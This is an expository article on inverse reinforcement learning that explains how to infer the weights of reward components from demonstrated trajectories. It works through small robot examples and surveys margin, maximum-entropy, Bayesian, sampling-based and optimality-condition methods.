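# Inferring the Weights of Reward Components from Demonstrated Trajectories

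## Trajectories, rewards and the two ways to split them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. The agent might be a driver, a pilot, a pedestrian or a robot. An observer assumes that the agent was pursuing a reward, a numerical score that accumulates as it acts, and looks for the reward that best explains the record. Usually the observer starts with a list of things the agent may care about, such as speed, effort and safety, but doesn't know how much each one counts. The reward is then a weighted sum of these components, and the task is to find the weights.

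People often act on such weights without being able to state them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a learning algorithm must be given it as a function of the situation on the road. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

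The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started with an optimal policy and a set of constraints and derived, in some simple cases, the criterion that would produce that policy. A year later the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the version that later work usually cites, which is to find every quadratic cost for which a given linear feedback rule on a linear system is optimal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the question from Kalman to 1970s economics, where Keeney and Raiffa tried to recover utilities from choices with immediate outcomes and Sargent studied how labour demand changes over time. Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for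 Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, found that the set is large, and proposed three algorithms for choosing a reward from it.

Control engineers and movement scientists mostly call the same problem inverse optimal control, and they usually know the system's dynamics and have a list of cost terms. However, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reserves that name for learning the agent's rule for choosing actions instead of its reward.

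### States, actions and returns

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which contains everything relevant to what can happen next, and takes an *action*. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent chooses its actions by following a *policy*, which maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

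A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. A *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by the agent whose reward the observer wants to know. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Many authors multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The examples below omit discounting.

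The reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a)

Each φₖ is a *reward component*, one measurable quantity such as the torque a motor uses or whether a car has just hit something. Much of the literature calls it a feature or a basis function. The number wₖ is its *component weight*. Real applications use more components than the two or three that are enough for a textbook. Arora and Doshi describe a project that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 components from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

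### A robot, three routes and some puddles

Suppose a robot has to cross a room by one of three routes. Route A is short and wet, route B is long and dry, and route C is slightly longer than A with the same amount of water. Each step lowers the reward by w₁, and each step in a puddle lowers it by a further w₂, where both weights are positive. In the formula above, φ₁ is then −1 on every step, and φ₂ is −1 on every puddle step and 0 elsewhere.

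| Route | Steps | Puddle steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −(4w₁ + 2w₂) |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6w₁ |
| C | 5 | 2 | −(5w₁ + 2w₂) |

The observer sees the robot take route B. If the robot was maximizing its return, B must have had a smaller total penalty than A, so 6w₁ < 4w₁ + 2w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > w₁. The observer learns only that avoiding two puddles was worth two extra steps. The robot would take route B whether w₂ was just above w₁ or a thousand times w₁, and multiplying both weights by ten wouldn't change its route.

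Route C adds no information about the weights. It has as many puddle steps as A and one more step in total, so A has a higher reward at any positive weights, and any robot that prefers B to A also prefers B to C. If a robot took C, the observer would have to conclude that it made a mistake or that it cares about something the two components leave out.

A demonstration differs from a *preference*, in which a person or an agent compares two trajectories and picks the better one. When the robot demonstrates B in a room with all three routes open, an observer who assumes the robot is optimal can conclude that B is better than both A and C. A preference for B over C shows only that 6w₁ < 5w₁ + 2w₂, or w₂ > w₁/2, so A could still be the best route.

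### Components as rows, time steps as columns

A return is a sum over steps, and the reward at each step is itself a sum over components. All the terms therefore fit in a table with one row for each component and one column for each step. Say the puddles on route A lie at its second and third steps:

| Route A | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | −w₁ | −w₁ | −w₁ | −w₁ | −4w₁ |
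| Puddles | 0 | −w₂ | −w₂ | 0 | −2w₂ |
| Column total | −w₁ | −(w₁ + w₂) | −(w₁ + w₂) | −w₁ | −(4w₁ + 2w₂) |

Adding up the rows first or the columns first gives the same return:

Σₜ Σₖ wₖ φₖ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₖ wₖ [Σₜ φₖ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The quantity in square brackets is the *component total*, the sum of one component over the whole trajectory. With discounting, we multiply each column by γᵗ before adding the columns, and we can still exchange the order of the sums. The same holds for a policy whose results depend on chance, if we average the component totals over the trajectories it produces. Abbeel and Ng call these averages feature expectations, and write a policy's value as their weighted sum. So two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are.

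The row totals show how much each component contributes to the return, and the column totals show the same for each step. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, route A has a return of −8, of which time and puddles each contribute −4. The four steps contribute −1, −3, −3 and −1, so the middle two account for three quarters of the return.

The robot's behaviour does not determine either set of totals. Raise w₂ to 3 and the robot still takes route B, but puddles now make up 60 per cent of the total penalty on A instead of 50. The column totals can also change while the row totals stay the same. Suppose the penalty for each puddle applies when the robot steps out of it instead of when it steps in. With w₂ back at 2, the four steps of route A now contribute −1, −1, −3 and −3. The return is still −8, and B and C keep their returns too, because no route starts or ends in a puddle. An observer could not tell from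 the robot's choice among these routes which timing is the real one. (This is a case of potential shaping, a change to the reward that adds differences of a function of the state and leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.) An observer who insists that φ₂ registers on entry has ruled out the other version by assumption. Cao and colleagues consider separating the reward an agent gets now from the reward it expects later to be the fundamental challenge of the subject.

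In the table for route B, which the robot took, the puddle row is all zeros. The puddle component explains the robot's choice but contributes nothing to the return of the chosen trajectory, so one can see its influence only by comparing B with the route the robot didn't take.

### Planning, and planning in reverse

Ordinary planning takes the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward as given, and computes a policy with the highest expected return. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the three routes score −8, −6 and −9, so the policy takes route B.

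In the inverse problem, as Arora and Doshi define it, the observer has a set of perfectly observed demonstrations and a Markov decision process without its reward, and has to find the reward that best explains the demonstrations. That reward may not be unique. Planning in the puddle room gives a single route, ties aside, but every pair of weights with w₂ above w₁ explains that route. If the weights don't have to be positive, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes all routes equally good. Every method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates, and many methods run a planner repeatedly as they search for the weights.

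### What the weights are good for

Inferring a reward takes more work than copying the demonstrator. An engineer who wants a robot to behave like the demonstrator can use *behaviour cloning*, which treats the demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and fits a policy to them directly, without using a reward. It is simple and often works. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), its main weakness is that small errors take the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to go on and makes larger errors.

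Their illustration is a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never reached. A robot that learned a reward might find that the expert favoured roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and could look for such roads anywhere. Similarly, if the puddles in the puddle room dry up, a policy that copies the demonstration still takes the six steps of route B, whereas a planner with the robot's weights switches to route A and saves two steps.

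The Lucas critique in economics is a general version of this argument, and Cao and colleagues cite it as a reason to want the specific reward an agent faces rather than any reward that fits. People's decision rules are their best responses to their circumstances, so the rules change when the circumstances do, and an observer who knows only the old rules cannot predict the new ones. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the corresponding point in machine learning, that even a small change in the environment's noise level can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays as valid as before. Ng and Russell also thought that the reward was often a "much more parsimonious" description of behaviour than the policy, as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They had in mind modelling human and animal learning as well as building agents.

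How far a reward transfers depends on how tightly the data constrain it. The observer in the puddle room knows only that w₂ > w₁. In a second room, the robot can take three steps with one puddle or four dry steps. The dry route is better exactly when w₂ > w₁, so the observer can predict the choice. In a third room, the options are four steps with one puddle or six dry steps, and the dry route is better only if w₂ is more than twice w₁. The demonstration of B doesn't show whether it is, but watching the robot in the third room would. If the robot waded, the observer would know that w₂ lies between w₁ and 2w₁. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the general problem of choosing which environments to show the demonstrator so that as few demonstrations as possible yield a reward that transfers.

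The preference must also be stable. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, reports industrial uses of IRL on road graphs with hundreds of millions of states. It notes that one can reuse a learned reward for road type or safety to replan when the destination changes, but only if the reward reflects what travellers want. A weight that also reflects one city's congestion, or a quirk of the sensors, will be misleading in the next city.

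Weights are also easier to inspect than a policy. A policy for a large building lists actions for thousands of states, while the puddle robot's reward has just two weights, and only their ratio affects its choices. An engineer who thinks the robot is too willing to wade can raise w₂ and run the planner again, whereas changing a cloned policy would require new demonstrations. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns against treating the raw output of a neural-network reward as an economist's utility coefficient, and recommends that researchers report which differences in reward their data identify.

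None of this matters much to someone who only wants to match the demonstrator in the same setting. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, though they acknowledge that it may never recover that reward. In the puddle room, w₂ = 1.1w₁ and w₂ = 50w₁ reproduce route B equally well. The difference matters to an engineer who uses the weights to predict whether the robot would walk forty extra steps to avoid one puddle, because it would under the second pair but not under the first.

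## Fitting weights by comparing demonstrations with alternatives

Suppose the robot in the puddle room crosses it ten times, taking route B seven times, route A twice and route C once. No positive weights make all three routes best, so an observer has to decide how to interpret the three runs that didn't take B. Four families of methods do this differently. All of them use demonstrations rather than preferences, and compare the component totals of the demonstrations with those of other trajectories the robot could have taken. The robot averages 5.5 steps and 0.6 puddle steps per run.

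### Matching the component totals

Since policies with equal average component totals have equal value, Abbeel and Ng look for a policy, or a random mixture of policies, whose averages match the demonstrator's. Their algorithm takes those averages and a planner that finds the best policy for any given weights:

1. Pick any policy and compute its component totals.
2. Find the weights at which the demonstrations beat every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may sum to at most 1, since otherwise larger weights would always widen the margin.
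3. If the margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise plan with those weights, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first policy always takes route A. The demonstrations outscore it by the widest margin, 2.05, when w₁ = −0.73 and w₂ = 0.68. The weight on time is negative because the robot walks further than A requires. Planning with these weights gives route B. In the second round, the widest margin is only 0.07, at w₁ = w₂ = −0.71, and planning with these new weights gives route C. A mixture of 20 per cent A, 70 per cent B and 10 per cent C now matches the demonstrations exactly, so the algorithm stops.

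The mixture is right, but the last pair of weights would reward a robot for both walking and wading. The weights only steer the search towards policies still missing from the list.

The number of demonstrations that guarantees a good match grows only slightly faster than the number of components. On a 128-by-128 grid, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. Abbeel and Ng also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including an aggressive one that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the aggressive one. They say these weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

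### Requiring a margin

Maximum-margin planning returns a single set of weights. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed it in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) for outdoor robots, whose designers could draw a good path on a map more easily than they could set the costs of slopes and vegetation. The inputs are maps with the components recorded at every location, a demonstrated path on each map, and a *loss* that measures how far any other path departs from the demonstrated one. A simple loss counts the locations that a path visits and the demonstration does not.

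The method looks for small weights at which the demonstration beats every alternative by at least that alternative's loss, so a very different path must lose by more than a similar one. Noisy demonstrations make this impossible, so the method allows shortfalls at a price. Writing Φ(τ) for the list of component totals of a trajectory τ, and L(τ) for its loss, it minimises

(λ/2)‖w‖² + average over demonstrations of [ max over τ of (w·Φ(τ) + L(τ)) − w·Φ(demonstration) ]

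The bracket is zero when the demonstration scores higher than every alternative by the full margin. The first term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. To find the maximum, the algorithm runs an ordinary planner with the loss added to the reward, which gives the alternative with the highest combined total. It then moves the weights towards the demonstration's totals and away from that alternative's totals, shrinks the weights slightly, and repeats. Ratliff and colleagues trained the algorithm on one region of a map and tested it on another. Training on examples that kept to the road produced road-following paths in the new region, while training on examples that stayed out of sight produced stealthier paths.

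In the puddle room, suppose the routes meet only at their ends, so that A passes three places that B doesn't, and C passes four. With a very small λ, the ten runs give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5. At these weights B beats A by exactly 3 and C by exactly 4, the same as their losses. Any other split in which B has a majority and the robot takes A and C at least once each would give the same weights, for example six runs on B and two each on A and C, so we can't tell from the weights which of these splits occurred or how often the robot strayed.

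Gammelli and colleagues consider margin methods highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the others. Noisy behaviour often doesn't single out one reward, which was the main complaint of the researchers who introduced the next method.

### A probability for every trajectory

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) returned to matching averages in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they assigned a probability to every trajectory instead of using a mixture of policies. Many distributions match the demonstrated averages, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). This distribution is the most spread out and so adds no preferences beyond those the averages require.

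To find it, attach a multiplier wₖ to each matching condition and a multiplier ν to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w·Φ(τ) + ν = 0, and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·Φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The multipliers are the component weights, and w·Φ(τ) is the return. One more unit of return makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

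Fitting means choosing the weights that make the n demonstrations most probable. Their log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = Σᵢ w·Φ(τᵢ) − n log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z with respect to wₖ is (1/Z) Σ Φₖ(τ) exp(w·Φ(τ)). This equals Σ P(τ) Φₖ(τ), the average total of component k under the model. So

∂ℓ/∂wₖ = n × (demonstrated average of Φₖ − model's average of Φₖ)

The likelihood has no false peaks, so following this gradient uphill finds the best weights, if finite ones exist.

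With the weights at zero, the three routes are equally likely, and the model averages 5 steps, 1.33 of them in puddles. The robot took fewer puddle steps on average, so the penalty w₂ rises. It also took more steps overall, so w₁ at first falls below zero. As w₂ grows, the model shifts towards B, its average number of steps rises above the robot's 5.5, and w₁ rises again.

With three routes, one can also solve for the final weights directly. A and C differ by one step, and the robot took A twice as often, so w₁ = ln 2 = 0.693. It took B 3.5 times as often as A, so 2w₂ − 2w₁ = ln 3.5, which gives w₂ = 1.320. These weights reproduce the 7–2–1 split exactly.

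When the robot was perfect, the observer learned nothing extra from route C, but here the single run on C determines w₁. If the robot had taken A on that run, w₁ would have had no finite estimate. The scale of the weights now matters too. Doubling both weights would not change the ranking of the routes, but it would raise B's predicted share from 70 to 91 per cent, so the scale measures how consistently the robot picks the better route.

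### When outcomes depend on luck

The formula above works when the outcome of each action is certain. Suppose the robot can take a detour with a return of −2, or cross a plank with a return of 0 half the time and −10 the other half. The 2008 paper's approximation for random environments multiplies exp(return) by the probability of the outcomes. That gives the plank a weight of about 0.5 and the detour e⁻² = 0.135, so the model predicts that the robot will choose the plank 79 per cent of the time, although the plank's average return is −5. The good outcome contributes almost all of the plank's weight, as if the robot could choose which outcome it gets.

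Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by letting each action depend only on the states seen so far. They maximise *causal entropy*, the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. The solution works backwards from the end of the episode:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

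π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in that state. Replacing the "log Σ exp" with a maximum would turn this into ordinary planning. The plank now has a value of −5 and the detour has a value of −2, so the model predicts that the robot will choose the plank about 5 per cent of the time. The gradient is still the demonstrated averages minus the model's averages.

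*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal model is identical to the 2008 one when outcomes are certain. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Herman, Gindele and colleagues use a version that multiplies V(s′) by the discount factor, and warn that wrong transition probabilities can distort the fitted reward. Economists use the same action probabilities in dynamic discrete choice models.

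To compare the causal method with maximum-margin planning, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a hovering helicopter. They added noise to an optimal controller's actions and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps. The margin method produced a poor controller because the noisy flights' component totals don't match those of an optimal trajectory under any cost function. The controller planned with the causal-entropy weights did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. The theory guarantees that it will do at least as well for the kind of quadratic cost they used.

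### A distribution over weights

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. The observer supplies a *prior*, which describes how plausible each reward is before any data, and a model of how rewards lead to actions. In their model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed actions, and rescaling, gives the distribution over rewards, called the *posterior*. The method applies both to a separate reward for each state, as in their paper, and to a few component weights.

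The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples from it. PolicyWalk moves through the space of rewards in small steps, accepting or rejecting each step according to the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the current one's. It recomputes the optimal policy only when a step changes it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler that needs less computation because it steps through action values and computes the rewards from them. The paper also extends this sampler to continuous states.

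An observer who needs a single estimate can use the posterior's mean or its peak. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because the posterior often has several peaks. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated demonstrators, their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

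Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that scoring actions one at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, the action model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In the puddle room all three routes split at the door, so with α = 1 both models assign the same probabilities.

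They compared the models on taxi journeys around Pittsburgh, using GPS records from 25 drivers covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 components described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Each model predicted the routes of 7,403 journeys held out from fitting, given their start and end points.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Journeys at least 90% matched |
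|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action model is statistically significant but only about one or two percentage points. The test measures only prediction, since nobody knows the drivers' true weights.

A posterior also helps an observer decide what to watch next. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) built a small grid containing mud, water and lava with unknown penalties, and chose the starting points whose demonstrations they expected to narrow the posterior most. This worked better than choosing starting points at random. One earlier selection rule failed completely because it kept selecting a "jail" square that the agent could not leave,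 where the agent's actions were unpredictable but carried no information about the penalties.

Another Bayesian model would allow the ten runs in the puddle room to come from several robots with different weights, rather than one noisy robot. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses such a model and infers from the data which trajectories share the same weights.

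### Ten runs on the same route

Now suppose the robot takes B all ten times. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of B on each run is

1 / (1 + exp(2w₁ − 2w₂) + exp(w₁ − 2w₂))

Raising w₂ always increases this probability. With w₁ = 0, it is 96.5 per cent at w₂ = 2 and 99.99 per cent at w₂ = 5, and it never reaches 100. No finite weights therefore maximize the likelihood. The robot never waded, but the model assigns wading some probability at any finite weights, so gradient ascent keeps raising w₂. It also keeps lowering w₁, because the robot always took the longest route.

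A margin requirement or a prior gives a finite answer. The table shows the results when neither weight may fall below zero. The priors are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the rows for them give the peak of the posterior.

| Method | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy alone | no finite fit | no finite fit |
| Maximum margin, very small λ | 0 | 2 |
| Prior centred on w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
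| Prior centred on w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 0.23 | 1.99 |

A perfect robot's runs on B show only that w₂ exceeds w₁, and the margin or the prior determines everything else about the fitted weights. The zeros for w₁ come from a preference for small weights combined with the ban on negative ones, so they aren't evidence that the robot is indifferent to walking. Without the ban, the prior centred on zero gives w₁ = −0.78 and w₂ = 1.18. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising distance from a prior guess instead of distance from zero, as in the last row. A uniform prior between 0 and 5 on each weight would put the posterior's peak in the corner at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5, though the posterior mean would lie inside the square. For data like these, the whole posterior represents the uncertainty about the weights better than any single pair does.

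### The sum over all trajectories

The difficult part of maximum-entropy fitting is computing Z(w), a sum over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. A robot that chooses among four moves for 20 steps has about a trillion possible sequences of moves, and computing the gradient requires averages over all of them.

When the states are few enough to list, the sum can be computed without listing the trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination and store, at each state, the sum of exp(return) over all paths from there to the destination. These sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses the starting and action probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by the components and adding the results gives the model's averages. The amount of computation grows with the size of the network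 and the number of steps, and the algorithm must repeat both passes whenever the weights change. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The full sum is harder to compute for robot arms. The state of a seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven velocities, so a grid with just ten values for each would have 10¹⁴ states. Researchers therefore replace the full sum with a sample of trajectories, or avoid using alternatives by measuring optimality residuals, the amounts by which the demonstration violates the equations for an optimal trajectory.

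The choice of sample affects the weights. If the observer of the 7–2–1 runs leaves C out of the comparison, the remaining nine runs determine only the difference between the weights, w₂ − w₁ = 0.626. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that generated sets of routes can bias the estimates unless the analyst corrects for how the routes were generated. The usual correction is importance sampling, which divides each sampled trajectory's contribution by the probability of drawing it. *rePIRL* (2026), for instance, trains a policy alongside the reward, samples trajectories from it, and corrects for the difference between that policy and the optimal one.

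### Sampling with a planner: MO-IRL

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate their alternatives with an optimal-control solver, a planner for continuous movements. Their algorithm, MO-IRL, takes one demonstration and a list of cost terms, and returns a non-negative weight for each. Costs are negative rewards, so here Φ counts amounts of cost. If dᵢ is the difference between alternative i's component totals and the demonstration's, maximising the demonstration's probability means minimising

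log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−w·dᵢ))

MO-IRL changes the weights in steps. For a change Δw from the current weights w, each term in the sum becomes γᵢ exp(−Δw·dᵢ), where γᵢ = exp(−w·dᵢ). An alternative that already scores much worse than the demonstration under the current weights has a γᵢ near zero and hardly affects the step. In the puddle room, with B as the demonstration and weights of 0.693 and 1.320, γ is 2/7 for route A and 1/7 for route C. This rescaling is only algebra, so it doesn't move the minimum, but it shows which alternatives the algorithm can discard.

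The algorithm begins with every weight at 0.01 and the trajectory that the solver produces from those weights. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute a change in the weights from the alternatives kept so far, with a penalty on large changes.
2. Apply the change and run the solver to see what movement the new weights produce.
3. Accept the change if that movement is closer to the demonstration in estimated cost or in component totals. Otherwise try a quarter of the change, and give up after ten attempts.
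4. Add the new movement to the alternatives and drop the oldest.

In the reported tests, it kept only the latest alternative. For the simpler tests, it also compared the portions of each trajectory from 20 different moments to the end, to get more information from one demonstration.

Mehrdad and colleagues tested it against two earlier maximum-entropy algorithms. PI²-IRL uses a fixed set of 20 noisy variations on the demonstration. IS-IRL starts from the same kind of set, adds solver trajectories, and rescales them all by a single factor. The tasks were to steer a point past one, four or five obstacles, and to move a simulated seven-joint arm around four boxes using 37 cost terms. The researchers produced each demonstration by choosing the weights and running the solver, so they could score every result by its true cost. The table gives that cost in tens of thousands, followed by the learning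 time.

| Task | Demonstration | MO-IRL | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 obstacle | 0.504 | 0.509 (22 s) | 0.512 (35 s) | 1.803 (4 s) |
| Point, 4 obstacles | 0.509 | 0.606 (10 s) | 6.011* (86 s) | 6.389* (10 s) |
| Point, 5 obstacles | 0.497 | 0.561 (19 s) | 0.578 (93 s) | 6.094* (6 s) |
| Arm, 4 boxes | 7.607 | 8.635 (22 s) | 8.949 (51 s) | 322.703* (100 s) |

\* The movement did not reach the target.

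MO-IRL had the lowest cost in every row. PI²-IRL was faster on all three point tasks but learned much worse weights. It failed to reduce the weight of a cost term that pulled the point back towards the start. IS-IRL came close to MO-IRL in three of the four tasks, but with four obstacles it put so much weight on avoiding them that the point never reached its target. On the arm, MO-IRL used 14 sampled trajectories, compared with 55 for IS-IRL and 20 for PI²-IRL. Some of its samples went through the boxes, which small variations on a good movement would never do, and MO-IRL learned from these bad examples what to avoid. The researchers caution that better implementations could change the running times.

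The rescaling alone doesn't explain these results. On the four-obstacle task, MO-IRL failed completely when its acceptance test, its penalty on large changes and its comparison of final portions were all removed. Restoring the comparison got some movements to the target. Restoring the acceptance test as well got all of them there, though several hit obstacles, and the full version, which also includes the penalty, did best.

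When the researchers moved the boxes and the arm's target, the movement planned with MO-IRL's weights had twice the cost of the one planned with the true weights (365 against 183). But the arm hit the boxes with the true weights, which the researchers had tuned for the original layout, and avoided them with MO-IRL's. They suspect that small steps lead to better-balanced weights, but left this for further study. Although they knew the true weights, they scored only the resulting movements and did not report how close the learned weights were to the true ones.

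## Fitting weights from the conditions an optimal trajectory satisfies

The methods above compare a demonstration with alternatives, so they need a planner or a sampler to supply them. For continuous movements, an observer can instead fit the weights using the demonstration alone. If a trajectory has the lowest possible cost, no small change to it can lower that cost, so the observer looks for weights under which the demonstration meets this condition. As with MO-IRL, each component here is a cost, and the agent minimises the weighted sum.

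### Reading the weights off one trajectory

Suppose a robot has two moves in which to roll along a track towards a charger 11 metres away. Effort costs it w₁ times the square of each move, and being away from the charger costs it w₂ times the square of the distance left after each move:

cost = w₁(u₁² + u₂²) + w₂(x₁² + x₂²)

The robot first rolls 8 metres, stopping 3 metres from the charger, and then rolls 2 more, stopping 1 metre away. Moves towards the charger are negative because they reduce the distance, so u₁ = −8 and u₂ = −2.

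If these moves are optimal, the slope of the cost with respect to each of them is zero. A change to the first move shifts both remaining distances, while a change to the second shifts only the last one. After dividing by 2, the two slopes give

w₁u₁ + w₂(x₁ + x₂) = −8w₁ + 4w₂ = 0

w₁u₂ + w₂x₂ = −2w₁ + w₂ = 0

Both equations give w₂ = 2w₁, and the observer found this without any planning. In the puddle room, one run on route B showed only that w₂ exceeded w₁, because the robot had just three routes to choose from. This robot could have stopped anywhere, so the place where it stopped gives an exact ratio. The equations can also give different ratios. If the second move had been 1 metre instead of 2, the ratios would have been 1.6 and 0.5, and no weights on these two components would have made the trajectory optimal.

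Most real tasks have constraints. A hand must end at its target, and joints can bend only so far. The slope of the cost then need not be zero, because a constraint may block the cheaper direction. The *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* allow for this. If a trajectory τ must satisfy fᵢ(τ) = 0 and hⱼ(τ) ≤ 0, the main condition is

Σₖ wₖ∇Φₖ(τ) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇fᵢ(τ) + Σⱼ νⱼ∇hⱼ(τ) = 0

where ∇ collects the slopes with respect to every number in the trajectory. The *multipliers* λᵢ and νⱼ measure how strongly each constraint holds the trajectory back from a cheaper one. The remaining conditions are that the trajectory obeys the constraints, that no νⱼ is negative, and that νⱼ is zero for any limit the trajectory does not touch.

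Once the observer has recorded the trajectory, all the slopes are known numbers. The unknown weights and multipliers only multiply these slopes, so the main condition is a set of linear equations, J z = 0, where z lists the unknowns. Recorded movements never satisfy these equations exactly, so the observer chooses the z that minimizes ‖J z‖², with a rule such as "the weights sum to 1" to exclude the useless answer of all zeros. The size of J z is called the optimality residual. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd introduced this method in 2011. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl extended it to continuous time in *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* (2013), which also compares it with three earlier methods.

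Colombel (2022) points out in *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne* that the smallest residual can still be a bad one, because some weights will always fit best, even if the person was minimising something else. Colombel recommends checking that the columns of J for the weights are independent, that J as a whole has a nonzero solution, and that the weights and inequality multipliers have the right signs. Many researchers force the weights to be positive during fitting, but Colombel leaves them free so that a negative weight can signal a problem.

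### When part of a trajectory is enough

Observers often see only part of a movement, and the part they miss affects the equations because each move shifts every later position. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) treats the unseen future as an extra unknown.

Let the robot start 41 metres from the charger with three moves. It rolls 30, 8 and 2 metres, which leaves 11, 3 and 1, and this is optimal for the same weights as before. The observer sees only the first two moves. Let μ stand for the effect of the final observed position on costs still to come. The slopes now give

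−30w₁ + 14w₂ + μ = 0

−8w₁ + 3w₂ + μ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other removes μ and leaves w₂ = 2w₁, the correct ratio. Setting μ to zero, which ignores the future, would give a ratio of 2.14 from one equation and 2.67 from the other.

The coefficients, (−30, 14, 1) and (−8, 3, 1), are the rows of what Jin and colleagues call the *recovery matrix*. Its rank is the number of independent equations. With r candidate components and n numbers describing the state, there are r + n unknowns. Behaviour never fixes the overall scale of the weights, so a rank of r + n − 1 is enough to determine everything else. For this robot the required rank is 2, which the two observed moves provide. If the observer had instead watched the robot sitting at the charger, every row would have been (0, 0, 1), and the rank would have stayed at 1 however long the recording lasted.

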